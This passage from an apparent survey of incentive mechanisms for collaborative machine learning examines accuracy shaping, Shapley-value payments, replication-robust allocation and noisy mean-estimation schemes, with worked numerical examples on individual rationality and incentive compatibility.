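Here $m_i^*$ is the amount of data that the contributor would collect alone. Up to that amount, it receives only the accuracy that its own data would have produced. From there to $m_i^{\max}$, where it receives the full model, each further point earns accuracy worth slightly more than the point costs to collect. The small bonus $\varepsilon$ serves the same purpose as the extra cent in the cash menu.

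With ten equal contributors, $m^{\max}$ solves

$$0.93 + 0.000001(m - 10{,}000) = 0.95 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{10m}},$$

which gives about 26,084 points each. The next table shows one contributor's options when the other nine supply that amount, ignoring $\varepsilon$.

| Points supplied | Accuracy received | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.922 | 0.005 | 0.917 |
| 10,000 | 0.930 | 0.010 | 0.920 |
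| 20,000 | 0.940 | 0.020 | 0.920 |
| 26,084 | 0.946 | 0.026 | 0.920 |
| 40,000 | 0.946 | 0.040 | 0.906 |

The bonus breaks the tie in favour of 26,084. All ten contributors then receive the full model, so the coordinator never has to carry out its threat to hand out a worse one, but it must be able to. *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) suggests adding noise to the finished model or training it further on a skewed subset of the data.

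No other IR scheme without payments can collect more. A contributor can always secure a payoff of 0.92 by supplying 10,000 points, so it will supply a larger amount $m$ only if the accuracy it receives, minus $cm$, is at least 0.92. The coordinator cannot offer more accuracy than the full model has, so the most it can collect from each contributor is exactly $m^{\max}$. A larger pool raises this limit by improving the full model, but even with unlimited contributors the limit would be 30,000 points each, with a received accuracy of 0.95.

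IR therefore holds only with equality, so if joining also required a legal review that cost each contributor 0.001, all ten would do better alone. Karimireddy and colleagues say that their framework can be extended to cover fixed joining costs, but the coordinator would then have to accept less data.

The contributors would prefer the scheme that allows free-riding. If they split its 10,000 points evenly, each would have a utility of 0.929. Accuracy shaping collects 26 times as much data, but the entire gain goes into a more accurate model instead of to the contributors. Karimireddy and colleagues defend this on the grounds that it benefits the people who use the model, such as passengers in safer cars. A coordinator acting for the contributors would want a pool closer to 46,400 points than to 260,840.

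Accuracy shaping can also make training worthwhile when data costs too much for anyone to train alone, as it does in the example at 0.1 per point. Sharing the work among $n$ contributors has the same effect as dividing the cost by $n$, so four contributors are enough to bring the effective cost below the break-even level of 0.032. Ten contributors would supply about seven points each and receive a model with an accuracy of about 0.71.

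However, supplying nothing is also an equilibrium in this case, because a contributor whose partners supply nothing has no shared data to earn. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this outcome unlikely because its utility is lower. But the difference in utility comes only from $\varepsilon$, since contributors who take part spend 0.71 to get a model worth 0.71. Their other suggestion, that the coordinator can commit to supplying some data itself, is more convincing.

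### Verifiable and private costs

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove a theorem that they call "incentive compatibility", but it does not concern truthful reporting. They assume that the coordinator can verify everyone's costs. Each contributor then ends up with the utility it would have had alone. Cheaper data raises that utility, so contributors still have a reason to cut their costs.

The rule requires more data from more efficient contributors. If one of the ten halves its cost per point, the amount it must supply rises from 26,084 points to about 40,000, but its utility still rises from 0.920 to 0.926.

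If the coordinator cannot verify costs, the same contributor does better by hiding the improvement. By claiming the old cost, it can supply 26,084 points, receive the full model and get a utility of 0.933. The basic rule is therefore not IC in the sense of rewarding honest reports.

An appendix to the paper covers the case where contributors' costs are private, but the coordinator knows that each cost is either low or high and how likely each is. The coordinator publishes one curve for both types. Beyond the amount of data that a high-cost contributor would collect alone, each extra data point raises the accuracy a contributor receives by slightly more than the high cost at first, then by slightly more than the low cost. High-cost contributors stop where the slope changes and low-cost ones continue until they earn the full model, so the curve works like a menu of contracts.

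To prevent low-cost contributors from stopping early, the coordinator can give high-cost contributors a less accurate model, leave low-cost contributors an information rent, or combine the two. The table shows the two extremes for one contributor whose cost per point is either 0.0000005 or 0.000001, with the other nine still supplying 26,084 points each.

| | Low-cost supply | High-cost supply | Low-cost utility | High-cost utility |
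|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable costs | 40,000 | 26,100 | 0.926 | 0.920 |
| Private costs, no rent | 40,000 | 12,400 | 0.926 | 0.920 |
| Private costs, largest rent | 26,100 | 26,100 | 0.933 | 0.920 |

Without a rent, a high-cost contributor receives a model with an accuracy of 0.932, although the coordinator has one with 0.946. This no-rent extreme collects more data on average than the other extreme if the contributor is at least about as likely to have low costs as high ones. Individual rationality holds in both cases.

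### Fake data and the value of accuracy

Accuracy shaping rewards contributors for the number of points they supply, including invented ones. A contributor that made up 26,084 records at no cost would receive nearly the same model as the honest contributors. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that preventing this would require a way to verify data. Guaranteeing that contributors gain from joining can make the problem worse. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) notes that if a scheme guarantees everyone a payment above their costs, a source with no data can submit a random dataset and lose nothing.

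Bornstein and colleagues extend accuracy shaping to federated learning, where the coordinator never sees the raw data. They also let the coordinator pay contributors out of the value it gets from the model, and they drop the assumption that each percentage point of accuracy is worth the same. One value function they suggest is $1/(1-a)^2 - 1$, under which going from 98% to 99% is worth about 50,000 times as much as going from 48% to 49%.

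In simulations with 16 devices, contributors supply more than 10,000 times as much data as under a version with linear values. Much of that difference presumably comes from the value function, which weights the last percentage point so heavily that devices would collect more data under almost any rule.

The proof that the scheme is IR and removes free-riding has three conditions that a coordinator may find hard to meet. Devices must tell the server their costs and how they value accuracy, and they could misstate either. They must also report how many data points they used, and the proof assumes that number is correct. Finally, the shared model must be more accurate than every device's own model, which may not hold for a device with unusual data.

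### Contributors with different data

Procaccia and colleagues trained models on handwriting from two people to test whether data from different contributors are interchangeable. With the size of the training set fixed, the models made fewer mistakes on one writer's characters as that writer's share of the set increased. A rule that only counts data points does not account for this effect.

Such differences can also prevent a collaboration from settling down. Procaccia and colleagues give an example that works like three hospitals arranged in a ring. Each hospital has one common type of scan, which makes up two-thirds of its cases, and one less common type:

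| Hospital | Common type | Less common type |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

Each hospital is satisfied if the shared model has at least a one-in-three chance of having seen its common type. One random scan from A is enough for A. It is also enough for C, because it has a one-in-three chance of being type 3, C's common type. Likewise, a scan from B is enough for A, and a scan from C is enough for B.

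If A and B each label a scan, A can stop and rely on B. That leaves C without type 3, so C starts labelling. B can then stop, so A has to start again. Each hospital wants to label exactly when the next one in the ring does not, and three hospitals cannot all do that. So no equilibrium exists in which each makes a definite choice, although one always exists in which they choose at random.

A coordinator could instead tell each hospital how many scans to label. Even if it knows everyone's data and costs, finding the cheapest plan is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given number of samples is enough for a single contributor is NP-hard as the number of candidate models grows.

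They therefore approximate the answer. Whenever two candidate models would disagree too often on some hospital's cases, the plan must make it likely that at least one labelled scan shows which model is right. The chance that every scan misses the disagreement is a product with one factor per scan, so its logarithm is a sum, and linear programming can find a plan quickly. The number of samples the plan uses exceeds the minimum by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models. In a test on handwritten characters, the plan used 1.67 times as many samples as necessary with 5 candidate models and 4.2 times as many with 50.

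The coordinator still needs honest descriptions of each hospital's data. Procaccia and colleagues obtain them by refunding the full cost of the samples, which the coordinator must know. For two contributors, they prove that essentially no other payment works if a contributor's report can affect its payment only through the plan. Because the plan is approximate, it usually has some slack, and a hospital may be able to misdescribe its data to change its assignment by one scan without making the model too inaccurate. The hospital would try to be assigned that scan if the coordinator paid more than its cost, and to avoid it if the coordinator paid less.

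The refunds require an outside budget, but the coordinator can recover some of the money by charging each hospital a fixed fee. The scheme remains IR as long as the fee is no more than the hospital would have spent to reach the same accuracy alone. The coordinator can't know this limit exactly, because it depends on the data the coordinator is asking the hospital to describe. The coordinator must also be able to exclude hospitals that don't pay, which is impossible if the model is public.

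### Sharing the work of labelling

In active learning, the learner chooses which data points to have labelled, so that it can infer the rest from as few labels as possible. Cohen and Shao (2024), in *Incentivized Collaboration in Active Learning*, study contributors who each hold unlabelled data, can label only their own points, and want all their data labelled with as little work as possible. A scheme is IR here if no contributor expects to label more points by joining than by running an agreed method alone.

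Suppose that every point above some cutoff is positive, and that the cutoff is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. One contributor has points at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the other has points at 0.3, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.7. Each contributor working alone must label two points to find the cutoff. If they work together, each needs to label only one, because the first can label 0.5 and the second can then label 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the first label.

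Cohen and Shao prove that any method that minimises the total number of labels is IR. Suppose such a method made one contributor label ten points on average, when that contributor needed only six when working alone. The coordinator could have that contributor label its data alone first, then run the group method as before and fill in the contributor's answers from the labels it already has. The total would fall by four on average, so the original method did not minimise the total.

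However, finding the optimal method is NP-hard, and so is getting close to it. The usual substitute is a greedy method that asks for the label that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly. Its total number of labels is never too far above the minimum, but it is not IR. Cohen and Shao construct a case in which one contributor has about $n$ points and its partner has one. The partner's answer can lead the greedy method to ask a long series of uninformative questions. With $n = 400$, the first contributor would label about 100 points on average in the group, compared with fewer than three alone.

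Cohen and Shao use their proof to modify the group method so that nobody is worse off than they would be alone. The coordinator calculates in advance which contributors would do more work in the group than alone. Those contributors label their own data first, and the group method then reuses their labels. The total number of labels is no higher than under the original group method.

Contributors who label their own data first gain nothing from joining. To give everyone a strict benefit, the coordinator can occasionally pick one contributor at random and label everyone else's data first, which leaves that contributor with less to do. This works only if the others' labels provide information about the chosen contributor's data.

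Everyone must also know all the unlabelled data in advance, which may rule out medical records. The guarantee covers participation but not honesty, since it assumes that contributors keep their commitment to follow instructions. Cohen and Shao leave the problem of unreliable labels open.

### Combining money and predictions

Some contributors may want a better model and have money to spend, while others would prefer to be paid. Hu, Xu and colleagues design a scheme for such a group in *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (2026). Each party keeps its model private and submits only its predictions on a public dataset. A host combines these into better predictions, giving some models more weight than others, and returns a share of the combined predictions to each party as training data. Parties whose models get more weight receive more predictions, and any party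 can pay for extra ones.

If a party with 20% of the weight pays 0.1, it receives extra predictions worth 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125 at the scheme's exchange rate between predictions and money. The other parties divide the 0.1 in proportion to their weights, so the payments balance. Buyers always receive more than they pay at this exchange rate, but the extra predictions may be worth less to them than the rate implies.

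The guarantee for the models is also approximate. Hu and colleagues prove that training on the returned predictions raises a party's error by at most $\epsilon$, which depends on how much data the party has, how accurate the combined predictions are, and how far its data differ from the data the model will be judged on. Their bound reaches zero only with unlimited, perfect data. In their experiments, however, no party ended up with a worse model than it started with.

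## Proofs and counterexamples for payments based on the Shapley value

Suppose a buyer would pay 8 for a model trained on the records of hospitals A and B, 7 for one trained on A's records alone, and 5 for one trained on B's alone. If A joins first, it adds 7 and B then adds 1. If B joins first, it adds 5 and A then adds 3. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so A receives (7 + 3)/2 = 5 and B receives (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

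With $n$ contributors, there are $n!$ possible orders, and contributor $i$ receives

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\right],$$

where $v(S)$ is the value of a model trained on the data of group $S$, and $P_i^\pi$ is the group that joined before $i$ in order $\pi$.

*Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Cong, Luo and colleagues, 2021) explains why the Shapley value is popular in data markets. It is the only rule that pays out the whole value, pays contributors equally if they add the same amount to every group, pays nothing to those who never add anything, and pays the same total whether two tasks are valued together or separately. It also works with any measure of a model's value. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) still calls it the "canonical solution" for federated learning, but notes that an exact calculation requires evaluating $2^n$ groups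 for $n$ contributors, or about a million groups for 20 contributors. Larger schemes therefore rely on estimates, which add noise to the payments.

None of these properties is IR or IC. If the two hospitals could sell their own models for 7 and 5, both would lose by joining, and no other division of 8 would satisfy both. The same problem arises whenever data have diminishing returns. A contributor then adds the most when it joins first, so its average contribution over all orders cannot exceed what its data are worth alone. Joining may still make sense if the hospitals would otherwise compete for the same buyer, or if they also get to use the model.

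The formula also leaves out the cost of supplying the data. It is easy to exploit because it includes no check on whether the data and the list of contributors are genuine.

### Copying and false identities

Two contributors hold identical data worth 1. Whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 1/2. If one of them enters under $k$ identities, there are $k+1$ participants, each equally likely to come first, and that contributor receives $k/(k+1)$ in total. This is 2/3 with two identities and 9/10 with nine. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar use the two-identity case in *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) to argue that Shapley fairness is inadequate for goods that anyone can copy for free.

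The fairness properties themselves make copying profitable. If $k+1$ identical participants must receive equal payments that add up to 1, a copier who controls $k$ of them gets $k/(k+1)$, whatever formula the coordinator uses. To remove the gain from copying, a coordinator must therefore pay out less than the full value, treat seemingly equal participants differently, or make each identity costly.

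*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that data have diminishing returns ($v$ is submodular) and that a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the same data. Under these assumptions, adding copies never reduces the copier's total Shapley payment, which approaches the stand-alone value of the copier's data as the number of copies grows.

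Suppose that a contributor's data add 3 on their own, 2 when one other contributor has already joined and 1 when two have. With two other contributors, this contributor earns 2 by entering once, 2.33 by submitting the same data under two identities, 2.50 with three identities and 2.82 with ten. In each joining order, only the first copy adds value, and with more copies, the first one tends to join earlier, when the data add more. By the same reasoning, copying lowers the contributor's total payment if the data are complementary, meaning that they add more to larger groups.

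Han and colleagues also trained models on one dataset of forest types and two of photographs. In every setting, the copier's share of the total Shapley payments rose as it added identities.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) tests data copying on images of handwritten digits. Ten contributors each held 1,000 images of a single digit. Adding up to 50 copies of one contributor's images slightly reduced overall accuracy, so the copies were of no use to a buyer.

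They then paid two contributors for helping to train a model to recognise 0, 2 and 8. The honest one held images of 0 and 8, and the copier held images of 2 and 8. As the copier increased its identities from one to five, their combined Shapley value rose and the honest contributor's fell. In an idealised version, where a model recognises exactly the digits it has seen, five identities would raise the copier's share from 50% to 61%.

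### Remedies for copying

As a remedy, *A Marketplace for Data* reduces a seller's Shapley payment if the seller's data resemble other sellers' data. Ohrimenko and colleagues object that this also cuts the pay of honest sellers whose data happen to be similar.

Han and colleagues instead change how much weight each group gets in the average. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every group a contributor could join. Leave-one-out pays a contributor only what the full group would lose if they left. Han and colleagues' own "Robust Shapley value" reduces the weight of small groups, where a copier gains the most.

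The next table applies these rules to the two contributors with identical data worth 1. The similarity discount is assumed to halve a payment for each other identical dataset.

| Rule | Each, if nobody copies | Copier, with two identities | Other contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Similarity discount | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
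| Robust Shapley | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

All four alternatives remove the gain from copying, but they leave part of the value unpaid. Leave-one-out pays nothing even to two honest contributors, because the group could do without either of them. In the experiments, it was also sensitive to randomness in training. Under the Banzhaf value, a single copy leaves the copier's pay unchanged but halves the other contributor's, so a contributor could use it to drive out a competitor. Further copies reduce the copier's own pay.

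A copier might add noise to its copies to avoid detection. Han and colleagues prove that if each disguised copy adds at most $\epsilon$ to the value of a group that already contains another disguised copy, the copier gains at most $\epsilon$ per identity from the disguise.

Ohrimenko and colleagues make each identity costly instead. Anyone who contributes data must also submit a task and buy a model for it. Contributors pay a deposit on entry, and the market finally charges them based on how much more accurate the shared model is than their own. It divides this money using a Shapley value that counts both the accuracy of a group's model and the improvement for each member.

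In the idealised digit example, each contributor's accuracy rises from 2/3 to 1. Each pays 1/3 and gets 1/3 back. If the copier enters twice, the market collects 1 in total and the copier still receives half, but it has paid 2/3, so it loses 1/6. In the experiment, the two contributors' shares also stayed equal however many copies there were.

The proof by Ohrimenko and colleagues assumes that data are complementary, in which case copying would backfire even under the ordinary Shapley value. It therefore does not cover the diminishing returns that make copying profitable in the theorem by Han and colleagues. Ohrimenko and colleagues note that their assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and the digit experiment supports this, since both contributors held images of 8.

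The market satisfies individual rationality for contributors who already have their data and value accuracy at the market's price, because the improvement in accuracy is worth what they pay for it and they also receive a share of the money. Contributors who value accuracy less can end up worse off. People who want to sell data but have no use for a model cannot take part.

### Adding individual rationality to model rewards

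A coordinator who pays with models does not have to divide a fixed total, because it can copy the best model for everyone. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, use this freedom to make Shapley-based rewards IR. They measure the value of data by how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, since hospitals with different patients may not agree on a test set. Contributor $i$ receives a model worth

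$$r_i = \left(\frac{\varphi_i}{\varphi^*}\right)^{\rho} v(N),$$

where $\varphi^*$ is the highest Shapley value, $v(N)$ is the value of the full model, and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the coordinator chooses. To make a weaker model for a contributor, the coordinator adds noise to everyone else's data before training.

The values of 7, 5 and 8 for the two hospitals come from their paper. If $\rho$ is 1, rewards are proportional to Shapley values. Hospital A gets the full model, worth 8, and B gets one worth (3/5) × 8 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 it could achieve alone. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.92 raises B's reward to 5, and lowering $\rho$ to 0.5 raises the reward to 6.2. If $\rho$ is 0, both hospitals get the full model whatever they contribute, which brings back free-riding.

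Sim and colleagues also want the collaboration to be stable, meaning that no group could get better models for all its members by leaving. This can require a lower $\rho$ than IR does. In one simulation, one contributor's data covered the whole range of an input, and two others' data each covered half. All three got better models than they would have alone even when $\rho$ was 1, but $\rho$ had to be lower to stop the two with complementary data from leaving together.

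Their guarantee concerns uncertainty about parameters, which is only a proxy for accuracy. In tests on diabetes and house-price data, the rewards formally satisfied individual rationality, but about 15% of the time they gave contributors worse predictions than the contributors' own models did.

Sim and colleagues do not address IC, as they assume honest contributors and a trusted coordinator. Copying is less attractive when the reward is a model rather than money, because two weak models are worth less than one strong one. If hospital B entered twice with $\rho$ at 1, each identity would receive a model worth only 3.4. However, B might be able to cancel out some of the noise by combining the two models.

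In *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, Filter, Möller and Özçep keep the same reward formula but measure contributions by the percentage improvement they make to a group's model. They argue that the ordinary Shapley value rewards raising accuracy from 90% to 92% more than raising it from 10% to 20%. This claim is wrong, because the increase from 10% to 20% is larger in absolute terms too.

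Their version also makes IR harder to achieve. For the two hospitals, $\rho$ would have to be about 0.33 or lower. A contributor whose data add nothing to any other group gets a worthless model at every positive $\rho$, even if it could train a good one alone.

### Reciprocal fairness and over-contribution

Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*, use Shapley values to set payments between contributors who all receive the same model. Each contributor's payment is

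$$p_i = \varphi_i - a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is what the model is worth to it and $\varphi_i$ is its Shapley share of the model's total worth to everyone. Those who benefit more than they contribute pay the others, and the payments sum to zero. After costs, a contributor is left with $\varphi_i - c_i$. Murhekar and colleagues call this reciprocal fairness, because each contributor's total benefit equals its contribution as measured by the Shapley value. They also show that contributors can reach a Nash equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting how much data they supply.

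Their IR condition requires only non-negative utility. Alkarmi and colleagues ask whether contributors also do better than they would by training alone. They define the IR gap as

$$\Delta_i = u_i(s^*) - v_i,$$

where $u_i(s^*)$ is contributor $i$'s utility in equilibrium and $v_i$ is its outside option. If the gap is negative, its size is the upfront payment needed to persuade the contributor to stay.

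They compare Shapley payments with the externality mechanism, which they adapt from earlier work on public goods. Contributors propose how much data everyone should supply and what price each should pay for it. The rules prevent contributors from influencing their own prices. In equilibrium, each contributor has its costs refunded and pays for all the useful data it receives, including its own. Each contributor's price per unit equals the value it gets from the last unit. The payments again sum to zero, and the contributors supply the amounts that maximise their combined utility.

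The five clinics from the first section fit this model. The table allows fractions of a batch.

| Arrangement | Batches per clinic | Total in the pool | Utility per clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 4 | – | 0.64 |
| Pool without payments | 0.8 on average | 4 | 0.77 on average |
| Pool with Shapley payments | 5.3 | 26.3 | 0.75 |
| Pool with externality mechanism | 2.0 | 10.2 | 0.83 |

Shapley payments stop free-riding, but they make all five clinics supply too much, which leaves them slightly worse off than with no payments. Because the clinics are identical, no money changes hands in equilibrium. They oversupply because a clinic that supplied less than the others would have to pay them. The last batch costs 0.04 to prepare and raises the model's combined worth to the five clinics by less than 0.01.

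The Shapley value causes this by averaging over all orders of joining. In some orders a clinic comes first, and its last batch adds much more to an almost empty pool than to the actual one. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, Shapley payments never maximise combined utility when every contributor supplies some but not all of its data. If the contributors are identical, they always supply too much data in total. In simulations with three identical contributors, Shapley payments led to more data and lower combined utility at every cost level tested.

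### Similar and dissimilar contributors

Over-contribution does not break IR if contributors have equal costs and equally useful data. Suppose one of the five clinics supplies the four batches that it would have used alone. It joins first in one-fifth of the orders, and its data then give each of the five clinics a model worth 0.80. These orders add (1/5) × 5 × 0.80 = 0.80 to its Shapley value, which equals the value of the model it would have trained alone. The other orders can only add to this, so the clinic can always do at least as well as it would alone.

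The argument fails if a clinic's data are less useful to the others. Suppose two ordinary clinics can use each other's scans, and a third, specialist clinic benefits fully from both, but the specialist's own scans are useful only to itself. With the same values and costs as before, each ordinary clinic supplies about 5.8 batches in equilibrium and the specialist about 2.1.

The specialist receives a model worth 0.93 but pays the others 0.69 and spends 0.08 on its own scans. This leaves it 0.16, compared with 0.64 if it trained alone, so its IR gap is −0.48. Under Shapley payments, it pays nearly the full value of the others' data, even though it could have replaced much of that data cheaply.

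Contributors can also lose when their data do help others, as in the simulation described in the first section. Alkarmi and colleagues say this is partly because Shapley payments do not depend on a contributor's costs.

The externality mechanism avoids the problem when nobody's data are harmful, because joining works like buying data at a discount. A clinic working alone pays 0.04 for each of its four batches. In the pool of five identical clinics, each in effect buys 10.2 batches at 0.008. If clinics differ, the amounts that maximise combined utility still give each at least as much useful data as it would gather alone. The last unit is then worth no more than the clinic's own cost of producing one, so the price cannot exceed that cost.

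In exchange, the mechanism gives up reciprocal fairness. In one example, three dissimilar contributors received benefits ranging from 80% to 139% of their Shapley values. The mechanism may also be hard to run. Alkarmi and colleagues calculated its outcome directly instead of simulating contributors' exchange of proposals, and they leave open how participants would reach the equilibrium in practice.

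They also tested both mechanisms by training a small neural network on handwritten digits. Three contributors each held 400 images, spread evenly over the ten digits. When images were cheap to supply, everyone gained from joining under either mechanism. At ten times the cost, some contributors had negative IR gaps under Shapley payments. Shapley payments also produced a slightly more accurate shared model than the externality mechanism did, but lower combined utility.

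This result is hard to reconcile with the theorem, which guarantees non-negative gaps for similar contributors like these. The discrepancy may arise because the theorem describes an exact equilibrium, while the simulation adjusted contributions step by step using estimated Shapley values. The simulation also kept all three contributors in the pool and only calculated who would have preferred to leave, so it does not show how a departure would have affected the model or the remaining contributors.

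### Contributors whose data do harm

Data from one hospital can make a shared model worse for others, for instance because the hospital follows a different clinical protocol or adds noise to protect patients' privacy. Under the externality mechanism, such a hospital must pay for the harm, so the mechanism's individual rationality guarantee does not cover contributors whose data do more harm than good.

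With Shapley payments, whether the hospital gains from joining also depends on how the others' data affect it. Alkarmi and colleagues simulated three contributors with mutually useful data and a fourth whose relationship with them varied. If the others' data slightly harmed the fourth contributor, Shapley payments compensated it, and it preferred to stay even when its own data mildly harmed them. If it benefited from the others' data, it had to pay for that benefit, and it preferred to leave if its own data harmed the others or helped them too little.

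## Proofs for payments that compare one contributor's data with the others'

Rules that count data points, such as accuracy shaping, also reward invented ones. Checking whether the points look plausible doesn't help much, because a contributor can collect a few real ones, fit a curve to them and generate as many more as it likes. A coordinator with no correct answers to check against can still compare each contributor's data with everyone else's.

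Proofs that such payments make honesty worthwhile generally assume that contributors' data reflect the same underlying truth, that contributors do not collude, and that they have no outside stake in the result, such as wanting a rival's model to fail.

### Sharing the work of estimating an average

Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, study one of the simplest learning tasks, estimating an unknown average from noisy measurements. Suppose three laboratories want to know the average strength of a material, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 10. A laboratory that averages $n$ measurements has an expected squared error of $100/n$. Each laboratory wants to minimise its penalty, which is its expected squared error plus the cost of its own measurements. A measurement costs laboratory A 0.033, B 0.066 and C 0.1.

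A laboratory that works alone at a cost of $c$ per measurement does best by taking $10/\sqrt{c}$ measurements, which gives a penalty of $20\sqrt{c}$. The table compares this with three ways of sharing the work, assuming everyone follows the plan, and gives the number of measurements in brackets.

| Division of work | A's penalty | B's penalty | C's penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 3.63 (55) | 5.14 (39) | 6.32 (32) | 15.10 |
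| Lowest total | 4.20 (95) | 1.05 (0) | 1.05 (0) | 6.29 |
| Lowest total that is IR | 3.63 (71) | 1.73 (7) | 1.28 (0) | 6.64 |
| Equal penalties | 2.69 (41) | 2.69 (20) | 2.69 (13) | 8.06 |

The total penalty is lowest when A, which has the cheapest measurements, does all the work. But A's penalty is then 4.20, compared with 3.63 if it works alone, so the most efficient plan is not individually rational. Moving a little of the work to B brings A's penalty back to 3.63. Clinton and colleagues use this plan as their benchmark, although A does no better under it than alone. A coordinator who considers that unfair could choose equal penalties and accept a higher total.

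None of the three shared plans is incentive compatible if the coordinator gives everyone the overall average. Under the third plan, B can reduce its penalty from 1.73 to 1.41 by collecting nothing. If the coordinator requires seven measurements from B, B can invent them. Suppose the true average is 50 and B submits seven values of 100. The overall average is then about 4.5 too high, which gives A and C a squared error of about 20. B knows which values it invented, so it can subtract them and recover the average of A's 71 real measurements.

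### Adding noise when data disagree

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) develops a remedy for contributors with equal costs. Suppose there are 25 laboratories and each measurement costs 0.01. A laboratory working alone would take 100 measurements and have a penalty of 2.00. If all 25 cooperated perfectly, each would take 20 measurements and have a penalty of 0.40.

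The coordinator asks each laboratory for 20 measurements and then does the following for each one:

1. It pools the other laboratories' 480 measurements and sets aside 20 of them at random as a comparison set.
2. It finds the gap between the average of the laboratory's submission and the average of the comparison set.
3. It adds random noise to each of the other 460 measurements. The variance of the noise is proportional to the square of the gap.
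4. It gives the laboratory the 20 clean measurements, the 460 noisy ones and the variance of the noise.

The laboratory combines all of these with its own measurements, giving less weight to the noisy ones.

A laboratory must submit its data before it sees the comparison set, and its best guess at that set's average is the average of its own real measurements. If it takes 20 measurements and submits them unchanged, the expected squared gap between the two averages is 100/20 + 100/20 = 10. Adding 5 to every measurement would raise this to 35. Taking only five measurements would raise it from 10 to 25, even if the laboratory padded its submission with copies of them.

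The next table applies the formulas from Chen and colleagues to one laboratory when the other 24 are honest.

| What the laboratory does | Expected error | Cost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 20 measurements and submits them | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Takes 10 and submits them | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Takes 40 and submits them | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Takes 1 and submits 20 copies | 1.96 | 0.01 | 1.97 |
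| Takes none and invents 20 | up to 5.00 | 0 | up to 5.00 |
| Works alone with 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The proof that honesty is a Nash equilibrium has two steps. Chen and colleagues first fix the number of measurements and show that a laboratory minimises its error by reporting them unaltered and applying the weighted average to the data it gets back. They judge each strategy by its error at the true average that makes that error largest, because a laboratory that knew the answer would have no reason to measure anything. They then show that an honest laboratory's penalty falls and then rises as it takes more measurements. The coordinator sets the strength of the noise so that the penalty is lowest at 20 measurements.

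The coordinator must also assume that laboratories use the data as well as possible. If it set the noise assuming that they take a simple average, they could switch to the weighted average and take fewer measurements.

The scheme is IR in this example, since 0.74 is well below 2.00. However, honest laboratories also receive noisy data because their samples differ by chance, so their penalty is 0.74 instead of 0.40. Chen and colleagues prove that the total penalty is never more than twice the minimum. They also extend the scheme to data that are not normally distributed. Honesty is then only approximately optimal, but the most a contributor could gain by deviating shrinks as the group grows.

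This loss of efficiency occurs because contributors can invent data and process the results themselves. If regulation prevents laboratories from inventing data, the coordinator can share the pool with everyone who submits 20 measurements, and each laboratory has the minimum penalty of 0.40. If laboratories can invent data but must use the coordinator's estimate, a different version of the noise scheme can bring the penalty as close to the minimum as the coordinator likes.

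The proof depends heavily on the contributors' data coming from the same source. If one laboratory's samples really were 5 units stronger than the others', its honest submission would have an expected squared gap of 35, the same as for a laboratory that added 5 to its results.

Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. All the laboratories could add the same constant to their measurements and subtract it from their final estimates without changing their penalties or harming themselves. But anyone else who used the pooled data would get the wrong answer.

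### Unequal costs

When costs differ, an efficient plan takes most of the data from the contributor with the lowest cost, which leaves little to compare that contributor's data with. Clinton and colleagues therefore adjust the plan before applying the noise. If a contributor's penalty from working alone would be no more than four times its penalty under the plan, the coordinator asks it to collect as much data as it would alone and returns only the average of that data. The coordinator also raises any remaining quota that is too small to enforce. It then applies the noise procedure to the contributors that still depend on others' data, but gives them a finished estimate instead of the data. A contributor with a quota of zero receives the average of the others' data.

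Clinton and colleagues prove that the result is Nash IC and IR. They also allow for several kinds of data, so a hospital can trade records it collects cheaply for records it could not easily collect. If, for each kind of data separately, the original plan makes every contributor at least as well off as working alone, the total penalty is at most eight times the benchmark. Otherwise it can be up to $\sqrt{m}$ times the benchmark, where $m$ is the number of contributors.

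These limits are loose enough to matter in small groups. In the example with three laboratories, A and B both pass the test for working alone, so each collects its own data and has the same penalty as outside the scheme. Individual rationality is guaranteed for both, but neither gains anything from joining.

### The cost of stronger guarantees

IC holds only in the Nash sense, and IR also requires the other contributors to be honest. Clinton and colleagues prove that stronger guarantees would remove most of the benefit of collaborating. If a mechanism has a dominant strategy, every contributor that follows it has a penalty at least half as large as it would have alone, however the others behave. The same limit applies if a strategy is IR whatever the others do.

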